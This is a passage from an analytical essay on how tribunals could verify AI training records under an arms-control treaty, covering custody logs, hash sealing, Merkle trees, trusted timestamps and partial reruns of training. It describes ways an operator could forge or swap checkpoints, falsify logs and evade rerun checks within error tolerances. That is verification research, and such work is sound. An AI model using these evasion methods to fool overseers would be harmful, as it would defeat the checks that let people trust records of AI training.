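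Quick argues that the rules would affect only the weight of evidence, in reply to the objection that they would shut out victims who filmed atrocities on their phones and know nothing about hashes. The phone video would stay admissible, and investigators would explain why they could not do better. Limiting the rules to weight may help the proposal's chances with the ICC's judges, who have shown little interest in new rules on admissibility. Quick's answer to the court's limited budget is to train people and build capacity rather than wait.

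Quick overstates one point in describing the e-Court Protocol as lacking fields for hashes and custody chains. The version filed in May 2023 has both, but they are limited. The custody field covers dates and holders but not what each holder did to the file. The hash field specifies MD5, an old method. Quick mentions Flame, malware discovered in 2012, which showed that attackers could exploit MD5 to forge digital signatures. The International Criminal Court's *Explanatory Note* (2023) on that year's revision of the protocol lists changes to formats and numbering but none to hashing or custody.

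MD5 is a worse choice for training records than for a bystander's video. Someone who prepares two files can give them the same MD5 hash by adding specially computed filler to each, which takes only modest computing power, although nobody can realistically alter an existing file and keep its hash. An operator could do this with a forbidden checkpoint and a permitted one. If inspectors copied the forbidden checkpoint, the operator could later produce the permitted one and claim it was the file they had copied, and the recorded hash would match both. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

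### One checkpoint, line by line

Suppose an inspector wants to copy one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes. Many training programs also store three four-byte numbers for each weight (a more precise copy of it and two running averages), which adds 4.86 terabytes. Resuming training from that point requires all 5.67 terabytes. In this example, the operator has split the checkpoint into 1,134 files of 5 gigabytes each, and the equipment copies one gigabyte per second.

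| Line | Time (UTC) | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 May, 08:40 | Inspectors A and B enter the storage hall with the operator's engineer, C, under inspection order 17. |
| 2 | 08:55 | C points out the checkpoint and states that it is step 300,000 of run R-12. It has 1,134 files, 5.67 TB in all. The system gives 2 April as the date of last change. |
| 3 | 09:05 | A compares the server's clock with the inspectors' own. The server is 41 seconds slow. |
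| 4 | 09:20 | C opens the folder in read-only mode. B films the screen and notes the software version. |
| 5 | 09:30–11:05 | C copies the files to drive D1, which A has just unwrapped. The copying program computes a SHA-256 hash of each file as it reads it. |
| 6 | 11:10–12:45 | A reads D1 on the inspectors' own laptop and computes the hashes again. All 1,134 match. |
| 7 | 12:50 | A saves the hashes as a list and computes a hash of the list. A, B and C sign a page bearing that one hash, and C keeps a copy. |
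| 8 | 13:00–16:10 | A copies D1 to drive D2 and computes the hashes again. All match. |
| 9 | 16:25 | B puts each drive in a bag with a numbered seal. D2 goes into a safe at the site, which both sides also seal. |
| 10 | 16:40 | B leaves with D1. |
| 11 | 13 May, 10:30 | Evidence officer F receives D1 from B and finds the seal intact. F recomputes the hashes of 50 files picked at random, which match, and locks D1 away. |
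| 12 | 20 May, 09:00–12:15 | F makes a working copy for the tribunal's expert, G, checks it against the list, and reseals D1 under a new number. |

Most of these lines are there to help settle a particular dispute. If the state later claims that the inspectors changed the weights on the way home, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one the state's own engineer signed at line 7. If someone suspects that D1 was damaged in transit, D2 is still in the safe. Line 3 lets an expert match the server's time stamps to other clocks. The idea of hashing the whole list comes from a form at the back of the Berkeley Protocol, and it means that three people do not have to sign a page of 1,134 hashes. F still needs to make a third copy, on a different type of storage, to follow OHCHR's advice.

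Arms inspectors would probably find such a record familiar. *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024), from the European standards body CEN, sets out how to record the ownership, transfer and status of evidence involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials.

### What carries over from web pages to checkpoints

Most of what OHCHR wants investigators to capture from a web page has some counterpart in a data centre, but several of these are weaker.

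| Captured from a web page | Counterpart for a checkpoint | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The file's location in the operator's storage | Poorly: the operator can rename or move files at will |
| Source code of the page | The model's code and settings | Well, and it becomes essential, since the weights are useless without them |
| Image of the full page | A film of the screen and the list of files | Partly: it shows what the operator's software displayed |
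| Comments and the uploader's profile | Training log, scheduler entries, neighbouring checkpoints | Partly: the same party made all of them |
| Metadata | Time stamps, file owner, step number | Poorly: the operator's administrators can set them |
| Collector's name and clock | The same | Fully |
| Hash | The same | Fully |

The Protocol's search phase mostly does not apply, because inspectors cannot browse a foreign government's cluster and have to request material from its operator. They should still document the search by recording which folders they requested, what the operator refused, and what the operator said no longer existed. The Protocol's advice on hiding one's identity online is irrelevant to inspectors who arrive with an inspection order.

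OHCHR's preference for collecting only selected items works for public material, because the investigator chooses the items and others can still examine the rest. It works less well in a data centre, where the operator knows far more than the inspector about what is there, and a narrow request suits an operator with something to hide. Copying everything would be impractical and would hand over valuable secrets. A compromise is to copy one checkpoint and hash the rest, so that the operator could not replace them undetected after the visit. For a run with 100 checkpoints of this size, the hashes would fill less than four megabytes. Computing them means reading 567 terabytes, which would take about 95 minutes on storage that delivers 100 gigabytes per second.

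Write blockers work poorly for large clusters. An examiner can connect a seized phone to trusted equipment and copy all of its storage, including traces of deleted files. A large cluster spreads its files over thousands of disks, and only the operator's software can reassemble them. In the example, C opens the folder, and the inspectors receive whatever that software delivers. They can prove that they copied this output faithfully, but they cannot easily prove that it matches what is on the disks. Deleted checkpoints are also hard to recover, because a busy cluster soon overwrites the space they occupied.

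European judges have found trials unfair because of doubtful copies of evidence. The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* cites *Ciorap v. Moldova (No. 5)*, in which the domestic courts used an incomplete and possibly manipulated copy of a video of alleged ill-treatment and failed to obtain the original. A tribunal might face the same criticism if it accepted files that an operator had exported itself when inspectors could have made the copy.

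The Protocol's preservation rules apply with few changes, although following them costs more. Three copies of the checkpoint take up about 17 terabytes, which is affordable. Keeping the checkpoint readable is harder. A video from 2015 still plays on almost any computer, but reading these weights requires the right model code, compatible versions of several programs, and enough chips to hold 810 gigabytes in memory. If the dispute lasts as long as the Beirut bombing case did, F may also need to store a working copy of the whole software environment.

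Verification is the part of the Berkeley Protocol that transfers least well to training records. The Protocol grew up around public videos, which many people copy and which often show a recognizable place. An analyst who doubts one upload of a video can look for another copy or for footage from a second witness. Training records normally have one maker and no second witness. Source analysis can easily identify the maker, but the maker is a party to the case, so the file fails the test of independence. Technical analysis can establish little when the operator controls the time stamps. Content analysis is also harder, because a checkpoint has no shadows or landmarks to indicate when and where it was made. An expert can load the weights and find out what the model can do, which is valuable evidence, but the tribunal would need outside records, such as electricity readings, to establish when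 and where the model was trained.

### The 40 days before the inspectors arrived

Suppose R-12 was a forbidden run and the operator, warned of the visit, deleted the real checkpoint and replaced it with one from a permitted run under the same name. All 12 lines of the custody record would still be true. Line 2 would be true even though C's statement about the checkpoint was false, because it records only what C stated. The hashes would still match in The Hague, even ten years later.

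A judge could miss this problem because of how the Berkeley Protocol uses the word "authenticity". In the section on preservation, OHCHR uses it as archivists do, to mean that an item has not changed since someone collected it, and warns in a footnote that lawyers use the word differently. The substituted checkpoint is authentic in the archivist's sense but not in the lawyer's, so an expert could truthfully call it authentic and still mislead the court.

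Quick's sliding scale has a related weakness in cases between states. If better documentation means greater weight, the substituted checkpoint would get about as much weight as any file can, while the true scheduler database, copied to a memory stick by a defector who kept no notes, would get very little. Quick would let the judges see both, and a sensible judge might well prefer the defector's copy. But the judge would then be relying on motive, opportunity and other evidence, as in any free weighing of documents, rather than on the scale.

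The custody record is still needed, because without one the inspectors could be accused of tampering with a checkpoint even if it was genuine. But the record begins at 08:40 on 12 May, so it doesn't cover the time the files had already spent on the operator's storage. That was 40 days if the files' own date is right, but an administrator can set that date to anything with a single command.

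## The case for sealing records while the training runs

Sealing covers the 40 days before the custody record for run R-12 begins. On the day the training program saves a checkpoint, the operator computes the file's hash and sends it to an outside body, which records the date. If the operator later swaps the file, the new file's hash will not match the one the outside body holds.

The strict argument for sealing is that a tribunal should count a training record only if the operator sealed it before anyone knew there would be a dispute. The International Court of Justice already leans this way, as it showed in *Armed Activities* when it trusted the DRC's letter to the Security Council. Few training logs are sent to anyone outside the operator, and *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that an edited log shows no sign of the change.

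### Building the seal

The simplest seal is the hash of a single checkpoint. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, and an operator with fast storage can compute it in about a minute.

An outsider could guess a short record from its hash. If the record is "run R-12 stopped on day 30", they could hash that sentence for every day from 1 to 60 and see which result matches. The operator therefore adds a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until it opens the seal. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for markets in training data, adds such a number when committing to a model's weights.

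A training log grows line by line, and the operator can link its entries in a hash chain. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the entry at step $t$, $H$ is the hash function, and the two bars mean that one item follows the other. If someone changes the entry for day 12, that day's hash changes, and so does every later one. But a chain that never leaves the operator's machines is weak evidence, because the operator can edit day 12 and recompute every hash from there on. The operator can also delete days 31 to 60, and the entries for days 1 to 30 will still form a valid chain. Only someone outside who holds a later hash, such as the one from day 45, can show that the log once went further.

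A Merkle tree is more convenient for checkpoints. It combines many hashes into one, and the operator can later prove that a single item belongs to the tree without showing the others. To seal eight checkpoints from R-12, the operator hashes each one to get $h_1$ to $h_8$. It then hashes $h_1$ with $h_2$, $h_3$ with $h_4$, and so on, which leaves four hashes. Hashing those in pairs leaves two, and hashing the two together gives a single hash called the root. The operator sends only the root to the outside body.

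Months later, a tribunal's expert asks for checkpoint 5. The operator hands over the checkpoint and three sibling hashes, $h_6$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$, and the expert uses them to compute the hashes up the tree.

| The expert hashes | What the operator supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 5 | Checkpoint 5 | $h_5$ |
| $h_5$ with $h_6$ | $h_6$ | $h_{56}$ |
| $h_{56}$ with $h_{78}$ | $h_{78}$ | $h_{5678}$ |
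| $h_{1234}$ with $h_{5678}$ | $h_{1234}$ | The root |

If the last result equals the root that the outside body received, checkpoint 5 was one of the eight. The expert has learned nothing about the weights of the other seven. Doubling the number of items adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a tree of about a million items needs 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes. It also describes the best-known use of the method, Certificate Transparency, whose public logs record billions of the certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites.

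A sensible operator would make each of the checkpoint's 1,134 files a separate leaf of the tree. If the whole checkpoint had a single hash, one damaged file would leave the operator unable to prove any of it. With separate leaves, the other 1,133 files would still match their recorded hashes.

The outside body completes the seal by adding the time it received the root and signing the two together. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains, a cryptographic signature is made with a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed. The signed receipt is a trusted timestamp. An operator that keeps a copy can prove the date even if the outside body later loses its archive.

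### What a seal proves

If the operator of R-12 had lodged a Merkle root on 2 April, the inspectors who copied the checkpoint on 12 May could have asked for the sibling hashes and checked the file against the root on the spot. The check would have failed if the file had been a checkpoint from another run, renamed after the warning.

A match shows that nobody has changed the content since the operator lodged the root. It also confirms the order of the items if the hashes included their positions. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee checks a provider's training, puts each item's number in front of it before hashing, so the provider cannot later present the fourth checkpoint as the fifth. The match also shows that the file existed by 2 April.

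A cryptographic commitment to a checkpoint doesn't establish the earliest date the checkpoint could have been made, since the operator could have made it months before committing to it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) addresses part of this problem by having the other side supply a random number that the operator must include in the commitment. This shows that the commitment was made after the number was supplied, but the operator could still put an old checkpoint into a new commitment. To date the training itself, the random number would have to affect the training, for example by determining the model's starting weights.

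A seal also cannot show that the content was true when the operator sealed it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger protects the integrity of a record but does not establish that anyone carried out the training correctly. An operator could write a script that invents a loss value every few seconds and seal each one on time. In the case of the 60-day run under a 30-day limit, the operator could seal accurate records until day 30, then stop sending hashes and continue training.

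Sealing still makes lying much harder, because the operator can no longer wait to see what its accuser has found and then write a log to fit. It has to choose its story before it knows what satellite images, electricity bills or a defecting engineer will reveal, and it cannot correct mistakes later. It might seal both a true log and a false one, then open whichever suits the evidence, but a register that accepts only one series of seals for each run would prevent that.

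Sealing records also benefits honest operators. If an accuser produces a supposedly stolen log, the operator can open its own sealed version and show that it predates the accusation. The tribunal would still have to consider whether the accuser's log came from another run.

Philippe and colleagues worked out a partial remedy for omissions as part of a scheme for North Korea's nuclear disarmament. The United States wanted a full list of weapons sites at the start, but North Korea had reason to fear that an attacker could use the list to choose targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would seal the whole list, hand over only the root, and open one site at a time as talks progressed. Philippe and colleagues laid a grid of 151,200 points over the country and gave every point a leaf, including empty points. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North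 Korea would have to prove whether the declaration included that site. If it didn't, a special inspection would follow.

A training regime could require a Merkle tree with a leaf for every server for every hour, including idle hours. With eight chips to a server, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce 1.8 million leaves in 60 days, and proving that a record was in the tree would take 21 sibling hashes. An operator who wanted to hide training after day 30 would have to seal false "idle" records for day 45 on that same day, and measurements of the building's power use could expose them. The scheme would cover only the servers that the verifier knew about.

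### From Shavit's proposal to a design for rival states

In 2023, Shavit proposed that developers seal their plans as well as their results. Before training began, the operator would commit to the settings and the batches of data, and the chips' firmware would log a hash of that commitment. Because this would happen before the firmware took any snapshots of the weights, an operator could not pick false data to fit weights it had not yet seen. The snapshots have to come at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. Each snapshot's hash would stay in the chip's protected memory or go to a central server that the verifier trusts. If it went to the server, the chip would wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

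Shavit also wanted every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed. Otherwise an operator could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. The requirement would settle much of the argument over whether 40 scheduler entries are one run or 40 experiments, because only a new run would start from such weights.

The proposal works poorly for data that do not exist yet. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become its training data, so the operator cannot list them in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment to that kind of training, which developers now use heavily. An operator could still seal each batch as it is produced, which would preserve the order and the dates. This would lose some of the protection of advance commitment, because the operator could see how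 the run was going before committing to the next batch.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) keeps the sealing entirely outside the operator's chips. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI. One of its sample treaty rules would require developers to commit all checkpoints and their intermediate training data, without revealing them, to at least one independent governing body. Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the operator is a government working with all its companies and the verifier is a rival government that would like to steal the operator's secrets, so neither would trust a security feature in the other's chips.

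In this design, simple devices called network taps sit on the fibre-optic links in and out of a group of servers and hash everything that passes, without any information about what the data are. A glass splitter copies each tap's output, so the operator sees exactly what the verifier receives and can recompute the hashes to check that no secrets leave with them. Both sides store the hashes and record the arrival times on their own clocks. The operator keeps the underlying data and can write a manifest listing which hashes belong to which file or job. The verifier does not have to trust the manifest, because it can pick hashes at random and require the operator to reveal the data behind them inside an isolated group of computers at the data centre. Those computers test the data and report only the result.

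The taps only collect evidence for later examination, so experts can return to old seals with better software. An operator who cheats in 2027 would also have to pass the tests of 2032, which is useful because disputes last so long. This works only if the operator keeps the data. A root takes up only 32 bytes, so the main cost of sealing is storing the checkpoints.

A tribunal would also need to know what follows if a sealed record fails verification. Under Cankaya's draft, an operator fails the challenge outright if data are missing or do not match their hash. If the data match but rerunning the work gives a different result, the cause could be a false description or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate. The first rule may be too strict. Cankaya warns elsewhere that a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit and spoil a match, and that treating every fault as cheating would soon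 wreck an agreement. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to tell accidents from fraud, and Cankaya leaves that procedure to others.

The design suits inference, the everyday running of a finished model, better than training. When a model answers users, the text passing through the outer links identifies the work. During training, most traffic stays inside the cluster, so the verifier would need either a perimeter as large as the whole cluster or taps on the much faster internal links. Engineers do not yet know whether they can install these taps quickly and at a reasonable cost.

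### Sealing every step: Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma instead build the sealing into the training software. Their concern was scientific publishing, where a reader who doubts a result can often check it only by repeating an expensive run. Their software writes a certificate as the model trains, and anyone can check the certificate afterwards with little computation.

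At the start of each training step, the software records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state, along with hashes of the data batch. After the step, it records new fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state. The new fingerprints have to match the ones at the start of the next step, so the trainer cannot substitute a different model between steps.

Hashing every weight at every step would be slow. Liu and Sharma use a sketch instead, which means that the software multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed and much narrower matrix $Q$, and hashes the small result:

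$$r = \theta Q, \qquad Q^{\top} Q = I$$

The condition on the right requires the columns of $Q$ to have length one and be at right angles to each other. A cheat could in principle restrict changes in the weights to directions that $Q$ does not detect. Liu and Sharma prove that, for a randomly chosen $Q$, such a change almost surely has to affect many weights. This makes it easier to find by rerunning the step.

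The certificate contains two kinds of hash of the training data. One identifies the exact batch. The other is a series of quick hashes of overlapping passages, which a verifier can use to search for a particular text. If a treaty banned training on certain attack code, an inspector with a copy of that code could search the certificate for it. The search finds only exact matches, so a developer could probably defeat it by renaming variables in the code.

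The software then reruns some steps to check them. It hashes the records it has just written for a step and uses the result as a lottery number to decide whether to rerun it, so the trainer has committed to the records before learning whether they will be checked. *SciCheck* (2026) follows the same order, lodging a Merkle root before the draw. In Liu and Sharma's main tests, the software reran 1 per cent of the steps. If a rerun always exposes a falsified step, the chance that $k$ falsified steps all escape is $0.99^k$, which is 99 per cent for one step and about 5 per cent for 300.

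Finally, the software links each record to the one before it and signs each with a key that it uses only once. It derives each new key from the previous one using a function that nobody can reverse, so a thief who stole the current key could not rewrite earlier records, though they could sign later ones.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. The software detected random changes to the weights almost every time. It also detected substituted, added and removed data with near certainty when the amounts were large enough to poison a model. They then attacked their own sketch by altering a model only in directions that $Q$ should ignore, and the sketch exposed every altered model they report. For a model of 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, the method made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

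It is less clear whether a state would accept that overhead. On a 60-day run, a 19 per cent overhead adds more than 11 days, and Shavit thought developers would comply much more easily with an overhead of 1 per cent than with one of 20 per cent. The largest model in the tests is also about 200 times smaller than R-12, which has 405 billion weights, and crashes and restarts that are rare on a pair of chips do occur on a cluster of 10,000.

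For a tribunal, the signing program is a bigger worry than the cost. It runs on the trainer's own machine, where the trainer controls the memory, storage and scripts. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to make it hard for the trainer to extract its keys or imitate it. They explicitly assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, copy out its code, or alter it without invalidating the certificate. That assumption seems reasonable for a researcher who wants a higher place on a leaderboard, but it is a poor one for a government with its own codebreakers and months to work on the problem. Their design also allows for zero-knowledge methods, which would replace the assumption with a mathematical proof, but they chose the scrambled program for speed.

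Sending the certificate out as the run proceeds limits the damage from a broken signing program. The software normally streams each record to an outside site and does not store the certificate on the training machines. A state that broke the signing program in 2028 could not rewrite a certificate that an outsider had received in 2026. If the state broke the program before the run began, however, it could forge the certificate during the run, and the outsider would receive the forgery.

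### Who should hold the seals

Whoever holds the seals cannot read the records but controls the dates, so an office that answered to the accused government could receive a Merkle root in June and date it to April. Cankaya asks for an independent body but leaves open where the verifier would physically sit. The location matters because an operator might block an unwelcome seal before it left the building. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign running Merkle roots, so that later seals would reveal that an earlier one was missing.

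*OVIG* and *SciCheck* both record their roots on a shared ledger. *OVIG* uses a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain together, and the provider records the roots of the starting model and the dataset on it before training begins. A government would find it very hard to backdate an entry on a large public blockchain. But an operator could still record any number of contradictory seals on it, and the entries could reveal to everyone when a state's large runs start and stop.

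A rival state would make a good holder because it has no reason to help the operator backdate anything. It might deny having received a seal that clears the operator, but signed receipts would address this. A dishonest holder could also keep two versions of its register and show each side a different one. Certificate Transparency guards against this with consistency proofs, which let anyone check that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. The best arrangement is probably a treaty body that keeps the official register and automatically sends every root to all the parties. A tribunal would then have little reason to doubt a date unless it thought all the parties were lying.

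The parties would also have to trust the cryptography. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, designed a system for the United States and Russia to track warheads through chained commitments. It combines an American hash function with a Russian one, and the combination stays secure as long as either function does. The system still depends on each country's own inventory being accurate. They argue that keeping a fake second inventory would be risky, because a country could lose track of its own weapons and foreign satellites might expose the mismatch. This argument is weaker for AI. Engineers need true logs to restart a crashed run, but keeping a false set as well would carry no risk comparable to the theft of a warhead.

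Seals also have to outlast the dispute. Philippe and colleagues note that experts expected the hash function SHA-1 to fail many years before researchers produced two different documents with the same hash. They recommend making new commitments with a new function if doubts arise about the old one. There may be less warning next time. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that a new discovery threatens algorithms in current use, but would not say which ones. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. If a signature method failed, someone could forge a receipt with an old date, but plain copies of the root in several governments' archives would still be good evidence. If a hash function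 looked likely to fail, the operator would have to reseal the original files before it did, so it would need to have kept them.

### Runs from before the duty to seal

No one can seal a record retroactively. A root lodged today shows only that the file exists today, and the operator may have written it last night. For an older run, a tribunal can look for seals that people made unintentionally. A developer that released a model may have published the hashes of its weights. Engineers who watched their loss curves through a commercial service left a copy, made during the run, with another company. Many teams keep their code in Git, which chains each version to the previous one by hash, and an outside host may hold dated copies.

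The tribunal should not disregard a record just because it is unsealed. If only sealed records counted, a state could protect itself by sealing nothing, and a defector's genuine copy of the scheduler's database would not count. Judges can still believe an unsealed log that damages the case of the operator it came from, as they believed Kazini's testimony. Sealing matters most for records that an operator offers in its own defence. Once a treaty requires sealing, judges could fairly draw conclusions against an operator that failed to seal its records, but they could not fairly do so for earlier runs.

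A treaty could at least require each party, on the first day, to seal the hashes of every large model and checkpoint it held, without revealing any of them, much as North Korea would have sealed its list of sites. This would not make the older records more truthful, but it would help a tribunal test an obvious excuse. A state caught with a forbidden model might well say it trained the model before the ban, and the tribunal could then ask it to prove that those weights were in the hash tree sealed on the first day.

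## The case for rerunning parts of the training

A sealed record may still be false, and an expert can test it by rerunning part of the training. The expert starts from one checkpoint, computes the next, and compares the result with the operator's file. If the two differ greatly, something in the transcript is wrong, and the expert can show this without any theory about the operator's motives.

On this view, a tribunal should rely on a training transcript only as far as experts can repeat the training it records. This helps an innocent state most, because its log alone is weak evidence of compliance. Checkpoints that experts can reproduce by rerunning the training are stronger evidence, because a cheating state would need weights that training on the declared data actually produces.

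### Replaying one stretch of R-12

Suppose the tribunal's expert wants to check training run R-12 between steps 300,000 and 300,100. The expert loads the checkpoint for step 300,000, including the optimizer's state, then runs the training program on the 100 logged batches in their logged order, at the logged learning rates. The resulting weights should be close to the operator's checkpoint for step 300,100.

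How close they should be depends on how far the weights moved. Late in a run they hardly move, so even a false checkpoint may be very near the true one. The expert therefore divides the error by the distance moved:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}$$

Here $w$ is the starting checkpoint, $w'$ is the operator's next checkpoint, and $\hat{w}$ is the checkpoint the rerun produced. The double bars stand for distance, which combines the differences in all 405 billion weights into one number. If the rerun moved the weights by 20 units and finished 0.1 units from the operator's checkpoint, the error is 0.005. If the operator had filed the old checkpoint again under the new step number, the error would be 1.

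### Why honest reruns differ

Even an honest operator's rerun will rarely match the original exactly, because computers round. On a machine that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software.

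These small differences grow as training continues. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and the same batches, and measured how far the repeat drifted from the original. When they reran single steps, the drift was about 0.1 per cent of the gap between two independently trained models. When they reran the whole training, it was about 96 per cent, so the repeat ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. The software's deterministic mode, which is meant to remove such differences, reduced this only to 57 per cent. An expert therefore reruns many short stretches, each from the operator's own checkpoint, so that the drift has little time to build up.

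The expert still has to decide how much error to tolerate. Jia and colleagues would set the limit above the largest error in honest reruns and below the gap between unrelated models. That can leave a lot of room for cheating, especially when each rerun covers a longer stretch of training. *OVIG* reports tests in which an attacker who knew the limit tried to change a language model's answers to chosen questions while staying within it. A check on the distance between weights stopped every attack when the verifier reran one step at a time, but none when it reran stretches of 2,000 steps.

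*OVIG* proposes comparing gradients instead of weights. The method checks the full spread of differences, not just their total, so averaging cannot hide a large change to a few weights. It stopped every attack at both lengths. The researchers used ten GPU models to set the limit on these differences, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest steps exceeded it.

Even a 0.4 per cent failure rate among honest stretches is too high for repeated use. If an expert tests 459 stretches from each operator, about 84 per cent of honest operators will fail at least once. The researchers therefore tripled the limit for practical use. Almost no honest stretches then failed, although a limit set on one dataset rejected 1.1 per cent of honest stretches from another. The language model had 4 billion weights, but most of the tests trained only about 25 million of them.

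### Reruns that match exactly

If honest reruns matched to the last bit, the expert could just compare hashes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) achieved this in *OPEN-1B* for a language model with 1.61 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone can rerun any step and get identical weights, even on a different make of chip. To do this, the researchers fixed the order of every sum, the data, and the exchanges between machines. Where chips handle numbers differently, the researchers made them all copy the least capable one. A single ordinary computer can replay a step by doing the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn.

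With this method, training ran about five times slower than a well-optimized version. At that rate a 60-day run would take 300 days, which no state in a technological race would accept. Exact repetition on a single type of chip slows training much less, by up to 37.9 per cent, and better scheduling recovers part of that loss. *DASH* (2026) describes this approach as increasingly standard in industry because it helps engineers trace faults. A tribunal's expert would then need the same type of chip as the operator.

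*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites work that made reinforcement learning exactly repeatable too, and calls exact repetition of large models' training a "tractable engineering problem". Exact repetition would be especially useful for reinforcement learning, because operators cannot commit to all of its data in advance.

But an exact test also flags innocent faults. Chips sometimes compute a wrong result without signalling an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Google's Gemini team that such faults could affect training at their scale every one to two weeks. Developers look for these faults. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks that caught defective GPUs corrupting large runs, and *SCOUT* (2026) describes a system that replays pieces of live training on several machines to find the faulty one.

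If a 60-day run had nine unnoticed hardware faults, each in a different hour, an expert who reran 44 randomly chosen hours would hit at least one of them about a quarter of the time. One mismatch therefore does not prove fraud, but fifty in the same run would be very hard to blame on hardware.

An expert can also find where a mismatch began. *Verde* (2025) describes a procedure for two parties whose reruns disagree. The parties rerun the disputed steps with more frequent checkpoints, find the first interval in which their results differ, and repeat the process inside it. If they divide the steps into ten intervals each round, they could narrow 1,000 steps to one in three rounds, and a referee would have to recompute only that step. The cause of the mismatch might still be unclear, but a random fault is unlikely to push a model towards a forbidden skill.

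### From proof of work to proof of data

Jia and colleagues designed their method to help developers prove ownership of stolen models and customers check that hired firms had done their work, not to verify treaties. The trainer would keep checkpoints, lists of batches and settings. The verifier would then rerun the stretches of training in which the weights changed most, because the researchers expected a forger's shortcuts to show there. They aimed to make forgery require at least as much computation as honest training, but other researchers later forged records that passed these checks with less computation.

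A government may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training cost. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore asked for protection against any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. They call a transcript faithful if training on the declared data, with the declared settings, produces the declared checkpoints. They call it unique if the operator cannot find a second transcript, with different data, that would also produce the same final model when actually run.

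A rerun tests only whether the transcript is faithful. A transcript that begins with the finished model and takes no further steps is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't show how the model was made. To secure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues tie the start of the run to its data. The operator hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a random number, and uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the data order. If the operator later swaps one document, the seed changes and the required order becomes completely different, so the old checkpoints no longer match it.

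The expert then needs a way to tell whether a checkpoint has seen the claimed data in the claimed order. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model does slightly better, for a while, on text it has just trained on. For a passage $d$ and weights $W$, they measure

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, $M$ was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had seen a passage, then fell. So if the passages assigned to steps 5,001 to 6,000 show no peak at the checkpoint for step 6,000, that checkpoint probably did not come from those passages. The test requires no retraining. An expert who samples 1 per cent of the data can check every stretch of a run with about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in training. The effect was clearer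 in larger models, up to 1 billion weights, but appeared weaker near the end of training.

The memory test exposed transcripts that switched from one run to another partway through, and transcripts that listed data the model was never trained on. It cannot find data that the operator left out of the transcript, because the expert has no text to test, and this omitted data matters most under a ban on training with attack code.

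Rerunning part of the training can reveal undeclared data. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code to one stretch of training, equal to 5 per cent of that stretch's declared data. The memory test showed nothing unusual, but a rerun on the declared data ended too far from the recorded checkpoint. The weights had also moved unusually far during that stretch, which identified it as the one to rerun. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection, and that their method of fixing the data order does not work for reinforcement learning.

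*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two ideas to treaties. It lists further conditions that a genuine transcript should meet, such as checkpoints that improve at the usual rate, and limits on the computing power available to a forger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues say it is unclear which conditions would be enough. They also warn that the expert has to confirm that the training program really trains the model, because the operator supplies it. For example, the expert could replace the operator's function for computing gradients with a trusted one and see whether the results change.

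### What reruns caught and statistics missed

*SciCheck* compared rerunning with a statistical examination of the log. The experiments used 2,700 training runs, 1,620 for the main experiment and 1,080 as controls, on models with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some models classified particle-physics events, some told cats from dogs, and some compressed images of handwritten digits. A quarter of the runs involved no cheating. In the others, the trainer reversed the sign of some gradients, corrupted some of the training data, or skipped the last part of the training and filled in the log with statistics derived from the genuine part. The experiments tested each kind of cheating at strengths of 10, 30 and 50 per cent.

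The verifier first compared each step's statistics, such as loss and gradient size, with those from its own run. It then reran ten randomly chosen stretches of 50 steps each. The results below combine the two checks.

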